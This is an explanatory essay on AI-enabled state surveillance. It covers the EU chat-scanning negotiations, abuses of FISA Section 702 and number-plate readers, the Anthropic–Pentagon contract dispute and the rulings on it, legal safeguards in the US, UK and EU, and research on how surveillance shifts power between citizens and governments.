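Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. A paper dated 27 November, leaked from the Irish government, which now chairs the Council, proposes to make voluntary scanning permanent. As a supposed concession to the Parliament, it would add compulsory orders against individual users or parts of a service. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* reports that these orders would cover both known and new images, with a decision on grooming left for later. The paper would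 also remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning after all. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called the offer ridiculous because it combines mass surveillance with targeted measures, when the dispute was over which of the two to have.

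Member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December, and the final round of talks with the Parliament is due on 8 December. If the talks fail, services can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the July rules until April 2028.

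## Who controls the monitoring systems

European Union negotiators are arguing about whose messages a company may scan. Whatever they decide, the people who run the scanning will have considerable power. Someone has to hold the data, supply the software that interprets it, list the targets and decide who may search. Others may audit the searches, and someone can switch the system off. People in each role can abuse the system in different ways, and a safeguard that restrains one role may not restrain another.

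### Where abuse gets in

A company or agency that holds data can keep it longer than it promised, or sell it. The supplier of a model can train it to refuse certain tasks, and a dishonest supplier could train it to overlook the supplier's friends. Whoever writes the target list can add a critic's face, and the system will match it as easily as a criminal's.

Describing targets vaguely can have the same effect as adding names. Brown writes in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now* that in 2026 the FBI asked Congress for money to monitor and prosecute certain networks that campaign on migration, race and gender. The FBI described them as hostile to people with "traditional American views on family, religion, and morality". Software that applied this description accurately would flag many lawful campaigners, even if investigators intended to pursue only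 those who commit crimes.

People authorized to search surveillance data can misuse it. An FBI analyst once searched foreign-intelligence records for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that a foreign power was trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to satisfy the rules. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) quotes a letter from 27 civil society groups that lists this search among the abuses of the database, along with spying on members of Congress and on protesters of the left and right. *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that declassified court opinions also describe improper searches connected with racial-justice protests and the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

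Officials also misuse these systems for personal reasons. The police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used number-plate readers to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. The system logged every search, but he carried on for months.

Number-plate readers have also undergone function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Flock Safety, an American company, promotes its readers as a way to find stolen cars and wanted suspects, and lets police forces search one another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025. It found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. Some of these searches probably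 concerned crimes committed at a protest, but in many of them officers had entered a word such as "protest" without naming any crime. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) argues that Flock, which promised to read number plates, has built a system that can track dissenters.

Auditors can catch improper searches only if they see the evidence and keep their jobs. In March 2026 the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance issued a ruling. Two senators say it concerns how analysts may read Americans' messages without a warrant. Macon reports that the ruling is still secret, although the legal deadline for declassifying it passed on 13 September. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found no decisive success in the NSA's phone records programme. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which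 left it without a quorum.

The agency that runs a monitoring system usually holds the power to switch it off and has the least reason to do so. A private supplier might seem to offer an outside check, because an agency that depends on a company's model may have to accept the company's conditions.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The first serious test of that idea began with a contract between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won the agreement, worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from facts that neither side disputes.

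Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave the public. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

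Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon by email that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude, the company's AI model, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because the technology was not yet reliable enough.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions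 with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice followed on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

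### What the supplier could actually control

Anthropic had much less power over Claude than its dispute with the Pentagon might suggest. The company cannot see what the Pentagon types, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The ban on surveillance was a promise in a contract, and if officials had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a whistleblower.

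A supplier has more influence before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. This training can limit a state even when the company is not monitoring how the model is used. It is also crude, because a model that processes one request at a time cannot easily distinguish a terrorist cell's phone numbers from a trade union's. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it could find many of the refusals and reject the model.

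The state has other suppliers. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a ban seems to conflict with Hegseth's order that every contract permit any lawful use. He may have made an exception, or OpenAI's clause may forbid only what is already illegal. In an internal memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival. Even if every company refused, an agency could download a publicly released model and run it on government computers.

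### One judge for Anthropic, two for the Pentagon

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Mondaq notes that the government also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

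Lin did not give suppliers a right to impose conditions. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and the EFF points out that she did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse tasks, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble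 intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might fail to engage when officers needed it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with hostile or deceptive conduct. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review similarly concludes that the majority's wording could cover any software firm able to cut off a customer who does not pay.

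The courts disagreed mostly because they applied different statutes, but they also differed on the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published its views. Michael's memorandum partly supports both findings. It says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

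The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

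Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In the interview, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those complaints go well beyond the two restrictions in the court record. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, so the designation did not ruin it, but a small supplier threatened with the loss of every military customer might have given in before reaching a court. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

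### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. No general would want to wait on the phone during an attack. People who approve of Anthropic's conditions might also dislike another company's, such as a refusal to help defend an ally.

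This argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from somebody else, but it does much less to justify punishing a company that offers to leave. It also depends on elected representatives having already decided which uses are lawful. If Congress has never considered what AI can do with a nation's records, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to whichever officials interpret the old laws.

Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the EFF, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the government must not punish a company for refusing to take part in mass surveillance, but that people's privacy should not depend on closed-door negotiations between military officials and executives. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, and would outlast a change of chief executive. Until Congress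 passes one, a company's refusal can at least delay a use of AI and make the public aware of it, as Anthropic's did.

### What American law allows

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. American agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to records they buy, because the seller provides them willingly. An agency can therefore pay a data broker for location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. It might also break no law by using an AI model to turn those records into a profile of every resident. This is the main example of domestic surveillance in Amodei's statement. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, would restrict such purchases, but Congress has not passed it.

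The other large gap is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind the database in which the FBI analyst looked up the 19,000 donors. It lets agencies compel American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A secret court approves the general rules once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the database stores those messages too. If each target corresponded with ten different Americans, and no American wrote to more than one target, the database would contain messages from about 3.5 million Americans. The FBI can search these messages for a particular American without a warrant.

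Officials say that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Grayer's *FISA* (2026) reports that they also credit it with helping to thwart terrorist attacks, fentanyl smuggling and ransomware. Even many critics accept that it is useful. But these claims mostly concern collecting foreigners' messages, while the dispute in Congress is about searching the collected messages for Americans. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that investigators should not need a separate warrant to look at information the government already holds lawfully. Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the government could collect the messages without a warrant only because it was targeting someone else.

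The objection that requiring warrants would be impractical has become weaker, because the FBI now searches for Americans far less often. It did so 119,383 times in 2022, which would have meant nearly 480 applications every working day if each search had needed a warrant. The FBI tightened its approval procedures, Congress wrote them into law in 2024, and the number fell to 5,518 that year. In 2025 it rose to 7,413, or about 30 a working day, a 34 per cent increase that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls slight. AI could make these counts less informative, because a model might read millions of messages to answer a single request, such as an analyst's request to find every American in the database who seemed sympathetic to a foreign government.

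In 2024, an amendment to require warrants under Section 702 failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. After two short extensions in April 2026, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Collection continued because the law lets each yearly approval run its full term, and the current one lasts until March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees are pushing for renewal before their party takes control of Congress. One of them, Jim Himes, expects the new Congress to pass a very different version. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and has long wanted a warrant requirement. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and the House is due to sit only until 17 December.

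A warrant rule would still protect only Americans. Agencies could keep reading the messages of a target in Berlin or Nairobi, and searching for anyone there who had written to a target, without asking a judge about either person.

### Britain and the European Union

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) wrote its own policy on live facial recognition, and judges decide whether it complies with human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Shaun Thompson, whom London officers held after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Met's policy on similar grounds and lost. The Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the court found the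 policy's safeguards clear, precise and effective.

The ruling found the Met's present policy lawful but does not require the force to keep every detail of it. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, responded by urging Parliament not to over-regulate the technology and said around 80 per cent of Londoners support its use. Majority support is a good reason to permit the cameras, but it is less reassuring to a minority who think the cameras misidentify them more often. Their concern is one reason to set limits in statute or leave them to judges.

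Before British intelligence agencies can use their most intrusive powers, such as reading the content of messages, a minister must sign a warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. But Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, finds that even when the government does regulate AI, it exempts the agencies from many of the rules. The campaign group thinks the agencies probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It inferred this from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so its account may be wrong in places, and outsiders have no good way to correct it.

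The European Union's AI Act has banned most live biometric identification by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start before getting approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused they must stop and delete the results. The Act also prohibits software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile or personality traits.

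Much of what the Met does would be illegal under these rules. Its watchlists include people wanted for ordinary theft, which isn't on the European list, and its own officers approve each deployment. The European rules would prevent many of the Met's arrests, but they set a tighter limit on who can become a target. The Act has looser rules for searching recorded footage, and it does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. A European intelligence service could therefore use live face recognition in ways the Act forbids for police, unless national law prevents it.

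### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it stops best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Searches of people whom nobody has reason to suspect, such as the 19,000 donors | The judge hears only the officer's side, and purchased data needs no warrant |
| Split control | One official acting alone | Everyone whose consent is needed answers to the same leader |
| Search logs | Misuse by people who fear discovery | Officers enter false or vague reasons, or nobody reads the logs |
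| Independent audit | Bad habits across thousands of searches | The government withholds evidence or dismisses the auditors |
| Expiry date | Powers that outlast the reason for them | Legislators renew them in a hurry, or collection continues anyway |

Warrants and split control apply before a search, so they can prevent harm that logs and audits only reveal. They also slow urgent work, so the European rules allow police to start without approval in an emergency. The protection a warrant offers depends on the evidence given to the judge. Detectives obtained warrants against Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps after face matches, and Dillon and Lipps both say in their lawsuits that the judge did not get a full or properly checked account. Cryptography can make split control harder to evade, but it cannot make the agencies independent.

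Logs did not deter the police chief in Kansas, but they made it possible to count his searches. The protest searches became public because a group outside the police obtained the logs and read them. The fall in FBI searches after 2022 is encouraging evidence for combining audits with stricter approval, but it cannot by itself show that the FBI gave up the improper searches and kept the useful ones.

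A bill that passed the House in April 2026 combined several of these measures without requiring a warrant. An attorney would have had to approve each targeted search for an American, and the FBI would have had to send a written justification to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Deliberate misuse could have brought up to five years in prison. The Senate did not take up the bill because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. These rules might well have deterred a jealous officer or a careless analyst, but they would have done less to stop a president who wanted the searches, because the attorneys and the director all work for the executive branch. Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed that spring after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the director's office temporarily.

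An expiry date at least forces the government to ask for its powers again. Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform, and the lapse is probably part of the reason. But the agencies have not yet lost anything, because they can keep collecting for nine months after the law ran out. A stricter clause would end collection on the day the law lapses and require the agencies to delete the data they hold unless Congress renews the law. That would give opponents much more leverage, but a dispute over something like a digital currency could then stop intelligence collection under the law overnight.

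Deletion is also the only one of these protections that a later government cannot simply reverse. A new commissioner could rewrite the Met's policy next year, but could not use the cameras' records to identify innocent people who walked through Croydon during the pilot, because the software has already deleted their facial data.

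## How surveillance shifts power between people and the state

Rules and audits limit what officials may do with a monitoring system, but the system also changes what they are able to do. Power here means what each side can make the other do, and what it must give up to do so. A government can make people pay taxes or stay off the streets, but it has to pay police and loses trade and support in the process. People can make a government drop a law or leave office by voting, striking or protesting, but they lose time, jobs and sometimes their liberty. Surveillance can shift this balance without any new law by reducing what a government must spend or lose to repress people, and by making it harder for opponents to act together. It can also let a ruler manage with fewer officers, and so depend less on people who might refuse orders.

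### Jailing a few instead of paying everyone

An autocrat who wants to prevent protests can arrest opponents or spend money on things that keep most people content, such as clinics and pensions. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the choice depends on information. The most committed opponents are cheaper to jail than to win over, but the ruler often can't tell who they are, because people who fear arrest hide their opinions. So the ruler spends on everyone, which keeps moderate critics from joining the committed ones.

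Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented residents, ten of whom would organise a protest. The ruler can keep all of them content by funding clinics, which costs $100 per resident, or $100,000 a year. Jailing one person costs $5,000 a year. If the police know exactly who the ten organisers are, the ruler can jail them for $50,000 and close the clinics. If only one in ten suspects is an organiser, the police have to jail 100 people to catch all ten, which costs $500,000. Jailing suspects is cheaper than funding the clinics once more than half of the suspects are organisers.

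The other 990 residents lose their clinics, even though the police never arrest them. Greater accuracy makes them worse off here, although it usually reduces the harm to innocent people.

### The protest that lost its second member

Few people want to be alone at a protest. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

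Now remove the person with threshold 1. The first person still starts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the protest ends with one participant. (Granovetter replaces the missing person with a second one whose threshold is 2, which gives the same result.)

In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd protesting at step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

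r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. The table applies the rule to several changes in the original crowd.

| Change to the crowd | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Remove the person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| Remove the person with threshold 10 | 10 |
| Remove the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Remove the person with threshold 0 | 0 |
| Everyone wants one more companion than before | 0 |

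The police can keep the protest below ten people by removing any one of the first ten. They may not need to arrest anybody, since in the last row a slight increase in everyone's caution prevents the protest.

A tool that can identify a few attackers can therefore also identify a movement's first members, which is probably easier. An organiser has to contact people, and software that maps contacts is good at finding whoever is at the centre, whereas a lone attacker can stay silent. Early joiners are also much more common than mass murderers. If one person in a hundred would be among the first to join, the very accurate system in the earlier illustration would be correct for 91 per cent of the people it flagged, compared with 0.1 per cent when it looked for one plotter in a million.

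Real people are less predictable than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes join too early or drop out. In their version, a person with threshold T joins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage already protesting and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, somebody with threshold 2 who sees one protester has a 45 per cent chance of joining at each step, so the missing second member hardly matters.

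Macy and Evtushenko also simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, only a quarter of the crowds mobilised almost completely. With a little randomness, every crowd mobilised almost completely within about 25 steps, and crowds of 1,000 took only about ten steps. They suggest that this "spontaneous instigation" may explain surprises like the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

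A government probably can't make itself safe by jailing a list of known troublemakers, because in a large population other people will take their place. It would have to keep finding new instigators, or frighten people enough to raise everyone's threshold for joining a protest. Live monitoring could help it do both. In the simulations, when most people were reluctant to join, randomness kept protests from failing only some of the time, and neither model includes police who react to what the crowd does.

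The timing of repression also affects how well it works. Xu cites research finding that police in Guatemala destroyed opposition groups by repressing them while they were still organising in secret, but that repressing open protest caused a backlash and more dissent. Surveillance that detects opposition early lets a government act before open protest begins.

### Officers who might refuse

Rulers need people to carry out their orders. The Stasi had many employees and informers, but East Germany's security forces did not shoot when tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig in October 1989. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the need for human officers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to be as inhumane as their orders require. An autocracy that used AI to enforce its orders would not have that limit.

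Even partial automation would help a ruler. If clearing a city's streets takes 10,000 officers, the ruler has to rely on many who are lukewarm about the regime, but if it takes only 500, he or she can choose the most loyal. Xu adds that a government able to stop protests early depends less on its army, which lowers the risk of a military coup.

The evidence so far on whether surveillance replaces people is mixed. Chinese police departments that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. But Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations, so it still relies on many local people. In one case Xu describes, a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing and the software alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.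 Those officers could still let the petitioner travel.

Armed drones would remove more of that discretion. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### What Chinese counties did with better information

China introduced its police surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in stages, which let Xu compare counties that had a completed system with those that did not. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to software that searched websites for keywords. By 2005, about 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had completed this stage and about 280 had not.

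After 2005, county governments in the early group spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than Xu's comparisons predicted, figures he treats as lower and upper bounds. He identified the early group from awards the Ministry of Public Security gave for excellent work on the project, so local officials there may already have cared more about security. But spending in the two groups had followed similar paths until 2005.

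The second stage added street cameras and allows a better test. The government chose 660 pilot counties in three waves, spread fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which ones it chose. Using human rights groups' records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu estimated that a completed camera system led a county to detain about 0.1 more activists a year. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13, but only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The threshold model suggests that even this few detentions could be enough to matter if the police chose their targets well.

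Social spending changed roughly as his theory predicts. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-stage system, and the camera counties had about 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so the cost of extra policing cannot explain all of the shortfall. The numbers of welfare centres and school pupils showed no clear change.

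By 2017, the counties with cameras were detaining no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because arrests would be low whether the government had succeeded completely or had lost track of its opponents.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Much of the Golden Shield Project predates modern AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied China's purchases of facial recognition by combining news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies and facial recognition companies. One contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

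Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police there signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 of a standard deviation), compared with an average of 1.7.

It is harder to tell whether police purchases of facial recognition then reduced unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. To address this, the study used differences in the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder, rain and other weather conditions affect whether people in a particular city protest too. If a prefecture's police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured unrest produced about a quarter less of it. The result was only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the analysis. Purchases by bodies such as schools, hospitals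 and banks had no clear effect, which suggests that police use of the technology mattered more than general modernisation.

In average weather, the same increase in police purchases was associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4. In two versions of the analysis, that difference was not statistically significant. Facial recognition therefore seems to have reduced surges of unrest more than everyday unrest. This may be what a government wants most, since it can survive a steady run of small protests more easily than a sudden surge. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

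The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software and was three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance tools because it fears protest can therefore help fund the development of tools that other governments buy.

The Chinese results may not apply everywhere. Xu mentions that Iran and Syria also use digital tools to spy on people they consider threatening, but he limits his theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on revenue from natural resources. Iran has oil revenue, so its rulers can more easily pay off chosen groups while repressing others. Better surveillance might lead them to make more arrests without cutting social spending.

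### Surveillance that people hardly notice

Digital surveillance may provoke little of the resistance that could make it politically difficult for states. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises experimental and survey research by Xu in which digital surveillance deterred political participation. Xu concludes that it can expand quickly without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

Public acceptance of surveillance has limits. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) report two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, which asked about increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. They argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and may turn against a measure when they become more aware that the state intends to control them with it. Such surveys could overstate how widely people accept surveillance,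 because people in an autocracy may also hide their objections from researchers.

The obedience that surveillance produces may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they start to watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of disobeying. AI could slow this decline if it made punishment more reliable, because people would less often see offences go unpunished.

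### The same features in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including Flock's number-plate readers in the United States, British facial recognition vans and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. They found features that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary greatly with the type of government. Police used data that other agencies had collected for administration, regulations failed to deter misuse, and staff ignored procedures meant to ensure human oversight. Dividing a system among many agencies and companies did not reliably prevent abuse, because it could leave nobody clearly responsible.

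This comparison is a poor guide to how much harm each system does. If the equipment is much the same in both kinds of country, people's protection comes almost entirely from courts, newspapers and elections. A Londoner wrongly stopped by police can sue, complain to a newspaper and vote against the government, while a Uyghur at a checkpoint in Xinjiang can do none of these safely. But an election can also change a government overnight, and the new one inherits the cameras and databases.

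### Stronger individuals and stronger states

Supporters of surveillance can reply that power is already shifting toward individuals. Amodei expects AI to keep making it easier to cause destruction on an ever larger scale unless people take countermeasures. If one person could soon do what used to take a laboratory of specialists, a state that didn't increase its surveillance would lose power relative to that person. More surveillance might then only restore the old balance.

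Surveillance can offset the power that a would-be mass murderer might gain from a biological weapon, but the same cameras also watch trade unions, newspapers and opposition parties. If the state monitors everybody to counter that threat, it also gains power over a nurse who is organising a strike, though it had lost no power to her. The need to restore a balance of power therefore justifies measures that burden attackers and leave organisers alone, such as checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, much better than it justifies reading everyone's messages.

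AI may also help the nurse. It can translate her leaflets, explain labour law and help her plan. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media and other communications technology helped protest movements and populist parties, so new technology does not always favour the state. AI would help the nurse less if her employer or the police could read what she asked it.

### What frightened people don't tell their rulers

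Repression can leave rulers badly informed, because people who fear arrest will praise the government to neighbours, pollsters and chatbots whatever they think. Xu accepts that arresting people early may make others hide their views more carefully, which would worsen the lack of information that surveillance was supposed to fix. He thinks this gives governments a reason to hide much of their repression.

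Silence is particularly hard to interpret. In Granovetter's example, two crowds have almost identical opinions, but one produces a mass protest and the other a single protester. A ruler who sees only that protester might conclude that everyone else is loyal, when 98 others would join if a second person did.

China's county leaders have reason to conceal trouble because their careers depend partly on keeping their counties stable. Some scholars think press reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what those leaders hide. If surveillance stops protests before they happen, Beijing loses that source of information.

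Amodei finds it plausible that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never expressed their disagreement. Developers would have trouble checking such a list, because they would need to know what a sample of people really thought, and people who fear the government won't say. The AI might learn to recognise people who resemble past dissidents but miss discontented generals who have always sounded loyal. A ruler who only wants to prevent protests may still accept a list full of errors, but finding out why a harvest failed would require accurate reports.

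### Encryption, cameras and disguises for citizens

Citizens can also hinder repression directly by encrypting their messages, filming officials and using AI to search public records for signs of abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation exposed protest-related number-plate searches by reading police logs. Such evidence has most effect where courts will admit it, newspapers will publish it or voters will care about it. Where none of these conditions holds, a film may only help the police identify the person who made it.

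*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, calls on AI researchers to build more of these defences and proposes work on three kinds of tool.

- Privacy tools would limit what an AI system can learn about any one person, and keep logs that outsiders can check.
- Explanation tools would let a court establish whether a system had relied on something like religion or ethnicity.
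- Tools for the public would include software that alters a face in a photograph just enough to defeat recognition, and software that disguises patterns in internet traffic.

Barez and colleagues argue that a tool against surveillance can help people without defeating it, even if the state has more money and data and will win any arms race. A tool that makes recognition somewhat less accurate makes repression harder and may create doubt in court. They cite the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor as examples of cheap tools that shifted power towards citizens.

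That reply is convincing for tools that many people use. If only one person in 10,000 disguises their face, the disguise can single them out, but nobody stands out for using a popular messaging app that encrypts everything by default. The state can also store photographs and analyze them later, so a protester's disguise has to defeat every future version of the software as well as this year's. Barez and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and concede that authorities can ban such tools or demand the data in person.

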